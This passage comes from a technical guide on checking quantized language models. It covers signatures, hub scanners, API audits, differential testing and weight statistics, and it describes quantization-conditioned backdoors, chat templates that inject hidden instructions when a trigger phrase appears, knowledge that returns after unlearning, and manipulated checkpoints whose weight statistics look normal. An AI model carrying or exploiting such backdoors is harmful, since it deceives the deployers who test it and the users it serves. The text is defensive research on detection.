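| Third party's quantized file | The developer, the third party and the download site | The conversion, if the third party documents it and the source is public |
| Local quantization | The developer, the site that supplied the source, and the authors of the quantizer | The whole conversion |

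Using the developer's own quantized file involves the fewest people, but developers often don't publish one. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that developers typically release full-precision weights and leave volunteers to produce the GGUF files that people run. In April 2026 they counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face. GGUF made up roughly 89.5% of the quantized models there.

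A third party who quantizes a model can alter its weights, its chat template or both. The attack in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection* plants a backdoor during rounding, so the attacker must control the quantization step. Quantizing locally prevents this attack unless the attacker has tampered with the quantizer. It doesn't protect against a malicious source checkpoint, but it gives the deployer both the original and quantized models to compare.

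Repeating a third party's conversion is a useful check, and a matching file is strong evidence that the third party did what it described. With simple rounding, the same program and options should normally give the same file. Calibrated methods do long floating-point calculations, and small differences between machines may push some weights to a different level, so a mismatch does not prove tampering. A deployer who has made their own copy might as well use it instead of the third party's.

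Local quantization is the best of the three routes when the deployer has the source checkpoint and enough computing power. Simple rounding needs little computing power, so there is rarely a good reason to rely on a file quantized by a stranger.

### Hashes and signatures

The checksum should be a cryptographic hash, a short value that a program calculates from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A deployer can hash the model when testing begins and again when it reaches the production server. If the hashes match, the files are the same. This check covers files on disk, but not the copy of the weights that the service later holds in memory.

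A hash does not show who made a file. An attacker who controls a download page can replace the model and the hash printed beside it. Digital signatures address this problem:

1. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model and lists the results in a manifest.
2. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the publisher should have.
3. The deployer's software checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid result shows that the holder of the private key signed this manifest.
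4. The software then hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest, which exposes any later change.

The deployer still has to know whose key signed the model, because an attacker can also produce a valid signature under their own name. Sigstore, a free signing service, can tie a signature to an online identity. The commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the person checking a model to enter the identity they expect and the login provider that confirms it.

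The tools for this are fairly new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced software that can sign models of any size and format. The project belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group that turned the project's signature format into a specification in June 2025 (OpenSSF, 2025). NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also adopted the format, according to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). GGUF files, the ones most at issue here, have less protection. Fogel and colleagues found that people redistribute them without signatures or any record of how they made them.

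A valid signature shows who signed a file and that the file is unchanged, but not that the model is safe. A developer who fine-tunes a manipulated checkpoint, or a volunteer who converts one, can sign the result without knowing about the manipulation. A signature on a full-precision checkpoint also does not cover its quantized versions, because they are different files. Whoever quantizes the model has to sign the new file, preferably with a signed statement of which checkpoint and settings they used.

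Official and industry guidance is moving towards records of that kind. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) aims to make tamper-proof records of a model's metadata as well as its files. Sharif proposes in an Internet-Draft, which has no standing as a standard, that publishers sign both full-precision and quantized weights. Sharif supports this with an "88.7% success rate" for attacks on quantized models. Egashira and colleagues measured a gap in secure code of up to 88.7 percentage points for GGUF, and if Sharif's figure comes from there, it is a gap rather than a success rate.

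Signing guidance of this sort covers a model's origin and integrity, while the US standards institute's advice to keep monitoring quantized models covers their behaviour. A deployer needs both, because neither a signature nor a good test result can replace the other.

### What model hubs scan for

Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page says the site scans every file for malware each time someone saves a change to a repository. A file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed, so a file with no warning has not necessarily passed.

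Other scanners look for code that runs when someone loads a model. Pickle, the default format for weights in the PyTorch library, is a particular concern because loading a pickle file can execute commands hidden in it. Hugging Face says on its *Pickle Scanning* page that the site lists the outside code each pickle file imports. The site also uses scanners from two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI. On its *Third-party scanner* page about JFrog, Hugging Face says it added that scanner because of the risk of arbitrary code execution. It says Protect AI's product catches exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats. These tools miss some malicious files. Trail of Bits, a security firm, reports in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that it uploaded a malicious pickle file that the site's scanners did not detect.

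Even a perfect scanner of this kind would not find a quantization-conditioned backdoor, because such a backdoor contains no code. Fogel and colleagues showed that the scanners also missed malicious chat templates, which are much easier to read than model weights. They altered the templates of GGUF models so that an ordinary phrase in a user's message made the template add hidden instructions to the prompt. The attack left the weights untouched and needed no access to training or to the victim's servers.

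The phrase cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% across 18 models from seven families. A separate version made models insert links chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Without the phrase, the models performed about as well as before. Models that followed instructions well tended to be easier to subvert, though there were exceptions. Accuracy fell from 97.2% to 0.2% for Llama-3.1-70B, but only from 90.0% to 67.6% for Qwen3-4B.

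Fogel and colleagues uploaded several of these models to Hugging Face, where they passed every automatic scan, and then removed them. When the researchers reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, said that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Attackers have since used the idea. The trojan campaign that Düzgün uncovered on Hugging Face also involved an altered chat template.

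A template is text, so a deployer can check it in minutes. Fogel and colleagues released a tool that extracts the templates from two GGUF files, compares their hashes and shows any lines that differ. The best reference is the template in the developer's repository, at the revision named in the deployment record. Fogel and colleagues warn that many organisations customise their templates for good reasons, so a hub that flagged every difference would raise too many false alarms. This is much less of a problem for a deployer with one model, who can read the extra lines and ask why they are there.

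Automatic review might help hubs with the rest. Fogel and colleagues propose a scanner that looks for combinations of features typical of a malicious template. They say it would have flagged both poisoned GGUF files in their evaluation, though a careful attacker could evade it. *BadTemplate* (2026) instead proposes asking a language model to judge whether a template is malicious.

### Models behind an API

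A deployer who uses a model through a provider's API has no file to hash, so the deployment record can contain only what the provider discloses. The deployer should ask for the model's exact version, precision, quantization method and template, and for notice before any of them changes. In summer 2024, *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) found that only two of nine providers disclosed changes that would alter a model's output.

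Their test compares answers from the API with answers from a trusted copy of the model. For two answers to the same prompt, let $k$ be the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If $P$ is the trusted copy and $Q$ the API, the test estimates

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k].$$

The first two terms are the average agreement within each set of answers, and the last is twice the average agreement between the sets. If answers agree at 10 positions on average both within each set and between them, the result is $10 + 10 - 20 = 0$, as it should be when both sets come from the same model. If they agree at only 8 positions between the sets, the result is 4. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often a gap at least that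 large appears.

Gao and colleagues flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (individual models offered by a provider), and each audit cost less than a dollar. The test could not show whether quantization, a software error or something else was responsible.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, collect one answer from the API and 100 from a local copy of the model for each prompt. They rank the API's answer among the local ones by how predictable its words are. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried training classifiers to distinguish an original model's text from its 8-bit version's.

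The table shows how well these methods detected lower precision. Power is the share of trials in which a test detects a real difference. The figure for Zhu and colleagues is an average over cases in which the provider sends between 0% and 100% of its traffic to the quantized model.

| Method | Result for quantized models | Intended false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 77.4% median power over quantization and watermarking; much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit | 5% |
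| Zhu and colleagues, 4-bit | 39% to 64% power | 5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 8-bit | 5% to 13% power | 5% |
| Cai and colleagues' classifiers, 8-bit | 49% to 52% accuracy, where guessing gives 50% | Not applicable |

The results for 8-bit models are poor, since a power of 5% is no better than the false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues' test did better in their own experiments than in later ones, perhaps partly because their answers were longer and more varied than those Zhu and colleagues used. Cai and colleagues found that the test's power stayed below 20% on smaller models. On a larger one, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version. Some published backdoors activate at 8 bits, so passing such a test gives little assurance.

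Detection of 4-bit models may be better with well-chosen prompts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives the number of queries needed as

$$m^* = \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon q},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the share of traffic sent to the substitute, $q$ is the chance that one of its answers gives it away, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of missing it. For a very small Qwen model, one type of prompt gave $q = 0.42$. If a tenth of the traffic went to the 4-bit version, about 72 queries would be enough. Another type of prompt gave only 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 0.05, so the choice of prompt largely decides whether the test works.

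False accusations are also a problem. Zhu and colleagues traced one apparent mismatch to a missing space at the start of each answer. Gao and colleagues' test had flagged that endpoint in every trial, but flagged it in only 21% of trials after the space was restored. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that hidden system prompts, the standing instructions a provider adds to each conversation, can cause text-based tests to flag honest providers. Its method therefore examines which tools a model chooses to use, and detected a substitution in all 630 pairs of models tested.

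In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) limit false alarms by calibrating their test on many legitimate settings. On 26 honest endpoints, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. With 200 requests, it had at least a 69% chance of catching a provider that sent 10% of its traffic to a different model in 13 of 16 settings. When they calibrated the two earlier tests in the same way, neither caught any of the 10% substitutions. But Mei and colleagues count 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the right model as legitimate, so their test can't be used to check precision. *KBF* (2026), which uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, detected all 155 substitutions of one model for another and wrongly rejected none of 16 genuine endpoints, but it also checks only which model is answering, not its precision.

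After auditing an endpoint, it is often useful for a deployer to check whether it has changed, because the audit may then be out of date. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a one-letter prompt and record the probabilities the model assigns to its first token. Given a changed model and an unchanged one, their method would rank the changed model higher about 91.5% of the time. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, so they could monitor 189 endpoints for over four months. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned these probabilities. Their benchmark covered fine-tuning, pruning and random noise but not quantization, and an alarm does not identify the cause of a change.

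Some developers test the companies that host their models. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a public set of tests for hosts of its Kimi models, including long maths problems meant to expose quantization damage that short benchmarks miss. These tests may reveal a careless host, but a backdoored model can do well on ordinary benchmarks. Statistical comparisons also have limits. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial resellers, warns that passing one covers only the samples tested and does not certify that the provider is serving the right model.

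Stronger evidence requires the provider's help. Cai and colleagues suggest running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that can prove which code and weights it has loaded. In their test this reduced throughput by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with one. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptographic proofs on a small sample of requests to detect undisclosed quantization, among other things, and reports a throughput loss of less than 1%. Either method could tie an API to a particular audited model. If the provider offers neither, the deployer has to rely on the provider's claims about precision, and should run the safety tests through the endpoint users will reach.

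## Comparing behaviour before and after quantization

A deployer who has both the full-precision checkpoint and the quantized model can run the same prompts through each and check where the outputs differ. Software engineers call this differential testing and use it to compare two implementations of one program. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models*, treating the same weights in two number formats as two implementations.

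Comparing a model's behaviour before and after quantization suits quantization-conditioned backdoors because these attacks work only if the two versions behave differently. In 2024 Egashira and colleagues wrote that thorough testing of quantized models would largely mitigate their attack. But quantizing a model without a backdoor also changes some of its answers, so a deployer needs to know how much change is normal. Finding a rare behaviour can also take thousands of prompts.

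### Running the comparison

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the formats. Test every quantized file that users will run, loaded with the production settings.
2. Run the same prompts through the original and each quantized version, with the same chat template, system prompt, sampling settings and output limit.
3. Score both sets of answers by the same rules. Whoever does the scoring should not know which version wrote an answer.
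4. Read the answers on which the versions disagree. Scores may show that 3% of answers changed, but someone has to read them to notice that they all recommend the same product.
5. Repeat the comparison with fresh prompts.

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with their quantized versions. To match the settings, Kaya turned off random sampling and fixed the date that Llama's chat template inserts into each prompt. For two of the models, Kaya also ran 100 prompts twice through the same unquantized weights. The text came out identical, so the software itself was not adding differences. Deployed services usually sample, so a deployer should repeat the comparison at the production settings, with several answers per prompt.

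Testing with more than one system prompt is worthwhile. *Q-resafe* (2025) used an ordinary system prompt for most of its safety tests of quantized models, but for indirectly harmful requests it used one that told the model to always carry out the user's instructions.

Repeating the comparison on new prompts guards against chance findings. In Kaya's first test, the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B seemed much more compliant than the original on 200 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get round a model's refusals. On 400 new jailbreak prompts, the gap was only 3.8 percentage points and was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. New prompts also make it harder for an attacker to prepare a model for the test, since anyone can read the public test sets.

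### Behaviours that general benchmarks miss

The comparison should cover at least the behaviours that published attacks have changed, along with tool use if the model will act as an agent.

| Behaviour | Prompts | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals | Ordinary requests, including harmless ones that sound dangerous | Answers that decline |
| Harmful compliance | Harmful requests, both plain and disguised | Answers that do what the user asked |
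| Code security | Programming tasks that invite known vulnerabilities | Programs in which a static analyser finds one |
| Inserted content | Ordinary questions on many subjects | Brands, links or claims that only one version mentions |
| Tool use | Tasks with several steps and simulated tools | Wrong or failed tool calls, as well as finished tasks |

General benchmarks don't measure any of these directly, and their averages can hide a lot of change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared quantized models with their 16-bit originals on seven standard tests. Up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right, but the flips roughly cancelled out, so accuracy changed by no more than about 2%. Rounding mostly changes an answer when the model gives its top two options similar probabilities, and the original model often gets those questions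 wrong.

Measures of text quality can also miss safety losses caused by quantization. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 45 quantized versions of six models. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points while a standard quality score improved or dropped by less than two points. A GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B had the largest fall in refusals, yet its quality score rose by 8.5 points. A deployer who ran safety tests only on models with poor quality scores would have approved this version without testing its safety.

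An agent's final score can hide errors it made along the way. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer-service tasks. One model, Gemma-4-31B, completed 66.7% of its telecoms tasks at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, a smaller difference than the 1.5 points between repeated runs. But the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, so the agent usually had time to recover. When Jang and colleagues counted only tasks finished with two failed calls or fewer, the 4-bit agent scored 16.7 points lower than the 16-bit agent. Failed calls matter to deployers whose agents can spend money or delete files. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) also reports that quantized coding agents can keep their final accuracy while their tool use and the ways they fail change.

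Results for tool use also depend heavily on the prompt and the scoring, so a comparison needs more than one of each. In *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, Hu (2026) tested how well 8-bit and 4-bit agents recovered when a tool temporarily failed. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 8-bit version did between 50 points worse and 35 points better, depending on which of five prompts the test used. For Llama-3.1-8B with one of the prompts, the 4-bit version was 17.5 points ahead, 28.3 points behind or level, depending on which of three methods was used to choose the tasks to count.

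It is possible to measure how far two versions differ without scoring any answers. At each step a language model gives every token a probability of coming next. If the original gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the quantized version gives it $q_i$, the total variation between them is

$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that the average total variation is close to the share of decisions that compression changes. The median ratio between the two was 1.05 over 802 configurations, so a total variation of 0.05 means that about 5% of decisions will change. Finding the formats that differ most from the original this way takes little compute. The average is less useful against an attacker, because a model that misbehaves on one narrow subject can have a low average on everything else.

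### How much ordinary quantization changes safety

Safety results vary widely among quantized models that nobody tampered with. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) covers 66 quantized variants of four models, made with four methods that quantize a finished model and two that involve further training. Both kinds of method could make models less safe, and no method was consistently the safest across benchmarks, precisions and models.

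Later studies have mostly found modest changes at 4 bits, in either direction. *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B with 300 prompts per benchmark. The model complied with 53.7% of deceptive requests at 4 bits, compared with 42.7% at full precision. Its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, a difference of only 13 answers that could easily be chance. An AWQ version complied with fewer unsafe requests than the original. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 37.3% of harmful medical requests at 16 bits and 30.7% at 4 bits. Refusal rates varied much more between models, from 10.2% to 74.9% at 16 bits.

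Quantization changed Kaya's models in different directions. The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the same style also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at judging harm. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change on the jailbreak prompts. But when Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the 4-bit version produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original.

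Refusals change much more under some quantization formats than others. For each format in Kadadekar's study, the table shows the largest change in refusals for any model, as judged by another language model.

| Format | Models tested | Largest change in refusals (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
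| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 51.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 56.8 |

A 50-point fall in the refusal rate would therefore be extraordinary in a Q4_K_M model, but might occur in an AWQ model without any attack. Knowing the quantization method is not enough to predict the size of the change. In Kadadekar's study, an AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B had a refusal rate on harmful requests 22.7 percentage points lower than the original model's. Kaya made an AWQ version of the same model with different software, tested it on different prompts and found no clear change.

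Ordinary 8-bit quantization changed behaviour very little in these studies. In Kaya's tests with a supplied opening, 8-bit versions got a different label from the original on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rates moved by 1.2 points or less. Kaya recommends 8 bits to anyone with enough memory. This helps avoid accidental damage but doesn't protect against an attacker, since several published backdoors activate at 8 bits. The small effect of ordinary 8-bit quantization does make 8-bit models easier to check, because a clear change in behaviour is unusual and deserves investigation.

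### Unlearning that quantization undoes

Quantization can also bring back knowledge that a developer tried to remove. Unlearning is further training meant to make a model forget particular material, such as copyrighted books, private details or dangerous information. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six unlearning methods in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. Four of the methods are also designed to preserve the model's other abilities. Models trained with those four retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Quantizing to 8 bits made little difference. In another test, on news articles, GPTQ and AWQ restored about as much knowledge as simple rounding did.

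The cause is the same as in the attacks, although nobody in these experiments was trying to deceive anyone. Unlearning methods change the weights as little as possible to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so many weights round to the same level as before. *QUAIL* (2026) explains this using the gap between levels, $\Delta$. If a weight starts at a random point between two levels and moves by a distance $\delta$ smaller than $\Delta$, the chance that it rounds differently is $\delta/\Delta$. If the largest weight in a block is 200, for example, the levels are 25 apart at 4 bits and about 1.56 apart at 8 bits. A weight that moved by 1 then has a 4% chance of rounding differently at 4 bits and a 64% chance at 8 bits.

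With some newer unlearning methods, less of the removed knowledge returns after quantization. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery of knowledge at 8 or 4 bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found no recovery on a set of books at 4 bits, but some on news articles. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports less recovery than an earlier method designed to withstand quantization. A deployer who relies on unlearning should still repeat the developer's forgetting tests on the quantized model.

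### Using a trusted model as a control

When a quantized model behaves differently from its original, the deployer has to decide whether ordinary rounding could be the reason. The best way is to take a trusted model of the same family and size, quantize it with the same program, options and calibration data, and give it the same prompts. If the suspect model is somebody's fine-tuned version of a public model, the original developer's release is the natural choice. The change to look at is

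$$D = (S_q - S_f) - (T_q - T_f),$$

where $S$ is the rate of the behaviour in the suspect model, $T$ is the rate in the trusted one, and $q$ and $f$ stand for quantized and full precision. Subtracting the trusted model's change removes the damage that quantization would probably have done anyway.

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows how well this can work. They also quantized a model that had never been trained on the books. The scores below measure how closely each model's continuation of a passage matched the books.

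| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the books | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Never trained on the books | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Trained on the books, then made to forget them | 13.0 | 75.6 |

At full precision, the model trained to forget the books behaves much like the one that never saw them. After quantization, its score rises by 62.6 while the other's falls by 0.7, so $D$ is 63.3. Rounding does not normally make a model reproduce text from novels, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

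A control is less decisive when the change in behaviour is small. Two models from one family have different weights and so different rounding errors. Kaya made six copies of Llama-3.2-3B with random errors about as large as those of 4-bit rounding, and their compliance with jailbreak prompts changed by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. Rounding error alone could therefore explain a difference of five or ten points from a single control. Several controls give a better idea of the normal range.

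Kaya found that the exact rounding error can change an ordinary model's behaviour even when random errors of the same size do not. This pattern is therefore not evidence of tampering.

The kind of change can be more informative than its size. In the Gemma agent that Jang and colleagues tested, quantization mostly multiplied mistakes that the original already made. Only 0.18% of the 4-bit agent's calls to missing tools named one that the original had never tried to call. If a quantized model repeatedly does something specific that its original never did, such as mentioning one company, ordinary rounding is a poor explanation. Insecure code is harder to judge because ordinary models also write some.

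### How many prompts to use

Suppose a model shows a behaviour in a share $p$ of its answers. One prompt fails to reveal it with probability $1-p$, so the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent prompts is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

The table gives the number of prompts needed for a 95% or 99% chance.

| Rate of the behaviour | Prompts for a 95% chance | Prompts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
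| 24.9% | 11 | 17 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The top row shows how often Egashira and colleagues' manipulated Phi-2 refused ordinary requests at 8 bits. A single refusal would be weak evidence, because the full-precision version also refused 0.67% of requests and so had a 7% chance of refusing at least once in 11 prompts. A single unprompted advertisement would be much stronger evidence, because the original models almost never produced one.

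If a tester runs $n$ prompts and finds no malicious behaviour, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$. That limit is about 1% for 300 prompts and 0.1% for 3,000. A service that passes the larger test and handles a million requests a day could still misbehave about a thousand times a day.

This limit applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. Suppose a model gives a false answer a quarter of the time on a subject that comes up in one prompt in a thousand. A tester would need about 12,000 general prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one false answer, but only 11 prompts on that subject. Deployers should therefore write extra prompts about whatever an attacker would most like to influence, such as particular companies, medicines or political candidates.

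The prompts also have to be independent, because ten rewordings of one question give much less information than ten different questions. Jang and colleagues ran 114 tasks four times each. They calculated their margins of error by grouping the four runs of each task instead of treating all 456 runs as separate results.

To find out whether a behaviour has become more or less common, it is better to compare the versions prompt by prompt. The usual method is McNemar's test, which ignores every prompt on which the versions agree. Let $b$ be the number of prompts on which only the original shows the behaviour and $c$ the number on which only the quantized version does. If quantization has no overall effect, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed is

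$$P = 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c},$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than that. In Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts for Llama-3.2-3B, only the original complied with 54 and only the 4-bit version complied with 13. Chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in two million tries.

Even when all disagreements are in the same direction, the test needs at least six to bring $P$ below 5%. A behaviour that occurs on 0.1% of prompts would take about 6,000 prompts to appear six times. A tester who finds the same strange link in three answers should investigate without waiting for a significant result.

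A full comparison involves many tests, and some can look significant by chance. Testing five behaviours in four formats takes 20 tests, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%. Kaya used Holm's correction to limit this risk. The tester sorts the results from the smallest $P$ value to the largest, requires the first to be below 0.05/20, the second to be below 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first that fails.

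To show that the versions before and after quantization behave alike, the tester decides in advance how much difference is acceptable, then checks that the whole margin of error around the measured difference falls within that range. Kaya's limit was five points in either direction. Failing to find a significant difference is not enough, because the test may have been too small to detect one.

### What a comparison can miss

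A comparison covers only the behaviours that researchers thought to score, and published studies leave some out. Kadadekar's study, for example, did not cover leaks of private information, attacks spread over several messages, or prompts in languages other than English.

Input triggers are a more serious problem because the calculations above assume that ordinary prompts can bring out the behaviour. If the quantized model misbehaves only after a particular phrase, and no test prompt contains it, the rate among test prompts is zero and adding more such prompts will not help. Most of the image backdoors described earlier needed both quantization and a trigger. Models that nobody has tampered with can have a similar weakness. Agnihotri and colleagues found text that, when added to harmful requests, made the original model comply slightly less often and the 4-bit version slightly more often.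 Testers can use software to search for such inputs, although no search can try every phrase. Wang and colleagues found many inputs for which the safety of a model's response differed between two formats, even when both had 16 bits, and their search found more of them than standard methods did.

A test that loads the right weights but uses an ordinary cache will also miss changes caused by cache quantization. Some services quantize the cache of intermediate results even if they leave the weights alone. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) measured the share of normally refused harmful requests that models answered with a 4-bit cache. The share was 0.4% for Gemma-2-9B and 20.2% for Mistral-7B. Mistral's overall refusal rate fell by only 2.2 points, because it also began refusing some requests that it used to answer.

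Most studies use another language model to judge the answers, since reading thousands by hand is slow, and this judge can also be wrong. In a sample of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, Kaya's automatic judge found harmful content in an estimated 21.1%, while Kaya, reading them without knowing which version of the model had written them, estimated 38.3%. Many of the answers had reached the length limit just as they began to comply. The estimated effect of quantization was 6.2 percentage points from the judge's scores and 19.4 from Kaya's. If a judge misses half of all cases, finding a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of answers with 95% confidence takes about 5,990 prompts, twice as many as with a judge that misses none.

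Some judges overcount compliance with unsafe requests. Agnihotri and colleagues found that the 4-bit version of the small Qwen3-1.7B appeared to comply with 77.6% of unsafe requests, up from 56.7% at full precision, but 42% of its answers were repetitive nonsense, compared with 3% at full precision. Searching only for phrases such as "I cannot" is worse. On one set of 4-bit answers from Qwen3-4B, it counted 80% as compliant, whereas a model trained to judge compliance counted 46%. A deployer can guard against this by using a second judge and having people label a random sample of answers as well as those on which the judges disagree. When Kadadekar had a second model relabel 11,470 answers, the two judges agreed on 89.9% of them, and all ten models whose quality scores had hidden a loss of refusals were still flagged.

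Finally, differential testing does not detect harmful behaviour that both versions share, such as a backdoor that works equally well before and after quantization, or unsafe behaviour the model always had. In the clinical study, the medical model Meditron-7B refused only 10.2% of harmful requests at 16 bits, and a quantized copy with the same refusal rate would have passed the comparison. The deployer therefore also has to decide what rate of each behaviour is acceptable and check that the quantized model meets it, however the original behaves.

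## Looking for warning signs in weights and activations

Comparing outputs finds only the behaviour that some test prompt brings out. An attacker may have picked a subject that no tester thought of, so it would help to find signs of tampering in the model itself. Researchers have examined weights and activations, and have built scanners that search for input triggers. No method published so far reliably detects quantization-conditioned backdoors, although several work well on ordinary backdoors.

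### Large weights and wide rounding intervals

In the 2024 experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the insecure-code attack worked better on Phi-2 than on StarCoder-1b. The share of secure code fell by up to 80.1 percentage points after quantization in Phi-2, compared with 56.3 in StarCoder-1b. The researchers also found that Phi-2 had more large weights.

Large weights matter because they set the scale of their blocks in simple rounding. In the earlier worked example, the largest weight was 0.8, and everything between 0.3 and 0.5 rounded to 0.4. If the largest weight were 1.6, everything between 0.6 and 1.0 would round to 0.8. That interval is twice as wide, so a weight in it can move twice as far without changing the quantized model. The intervals in Phi-2 were almost twice as wide as those in StarCoder-1b.

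Egashira and colleagues suggest that measurements like this could show which models are vulnerable, and that developers could make attacks harder by keeping weights small during training. But Phi-2 had wide intervals before anyone attacked it, so wide intervals are not evidence of tampering. A check based on interval width could flag the clean Phi-2 and miss the manipulated StarCoder-1b. The comparison also covers only two models, which differ in size and purpose, so width may not be the main reason for the difference. A deployer can still reasonably treat wide intervals as a reason to test the quantized model more thoroughly.

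Attacks that use outliers should be easier to detect. The outliers in Zhan and colleagues' attack have to be present in the full-precision file, and they leave many zeros around them after quantization. A tester could therefore count the zeros in each quantized weight matrix and compare the counts with those for the developer's original release. Ordinary models also have some outliers, so the counts mean little without this comparison. Seo and colleagues, who reproduced the attack to test defences, did not try detecting it this way.

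### Manipulated checkpoints with normal statistics

Other attacks leave the overall distribution of weights almost unchanged. In *AGENTQ*, Liu and Yan (2026) attacked models that act as agents by calling software tools. At full precision, the manipulated models never carried out the malicious action in the main tests. Once quantized to the format where the attack worked best, they did so in 76% to 100% of cases. Liu and Yan also compared the weights of the manipulated checkpoints with those of the clean models from which they were made.

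| Statistic | Reason to measure it | Clean | Manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weights very close to a rounding boundary | An attacker may have pushed weights as far as rounding allows | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Share of the largest singular value | The attack may have changed a matrix mainly in one direction | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Kurtosis | The attack may have added extreme weights | 3.50 | 3.49 |
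| Relative quantization error | The weights may round unusually badly | 0.094 | 0.094 |

The first statistic, the share of weights very close to a rounding boundary, did not reveal the manipulation, even though it seems the most promising because the attack depends on rounding. In a clean model, about 2% of weights are this close by chance, since weights lie at more or less random positions between the boundaries. The manipulated checkpoint had the same share. The harmful change amounted to about 3% of the overall size of the weights and was spread over hundreds of millions of them, so it barely affected any total or average.

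These are representative figures for one attack on two model families, and other attacks may leave clearer traces. But they show that a model can have normal weight statistics and still be dangerous after quantization. Comparing each layer with a trusted clean copy would reveal that the weights had changed, but Liu and Yan say the change would look like harmless fine-tuning. Many models on public sites are fine-tuned versions of others, so finding such a change would be only weak evidence of an attack.

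### Weight detectors that need examples or a reference

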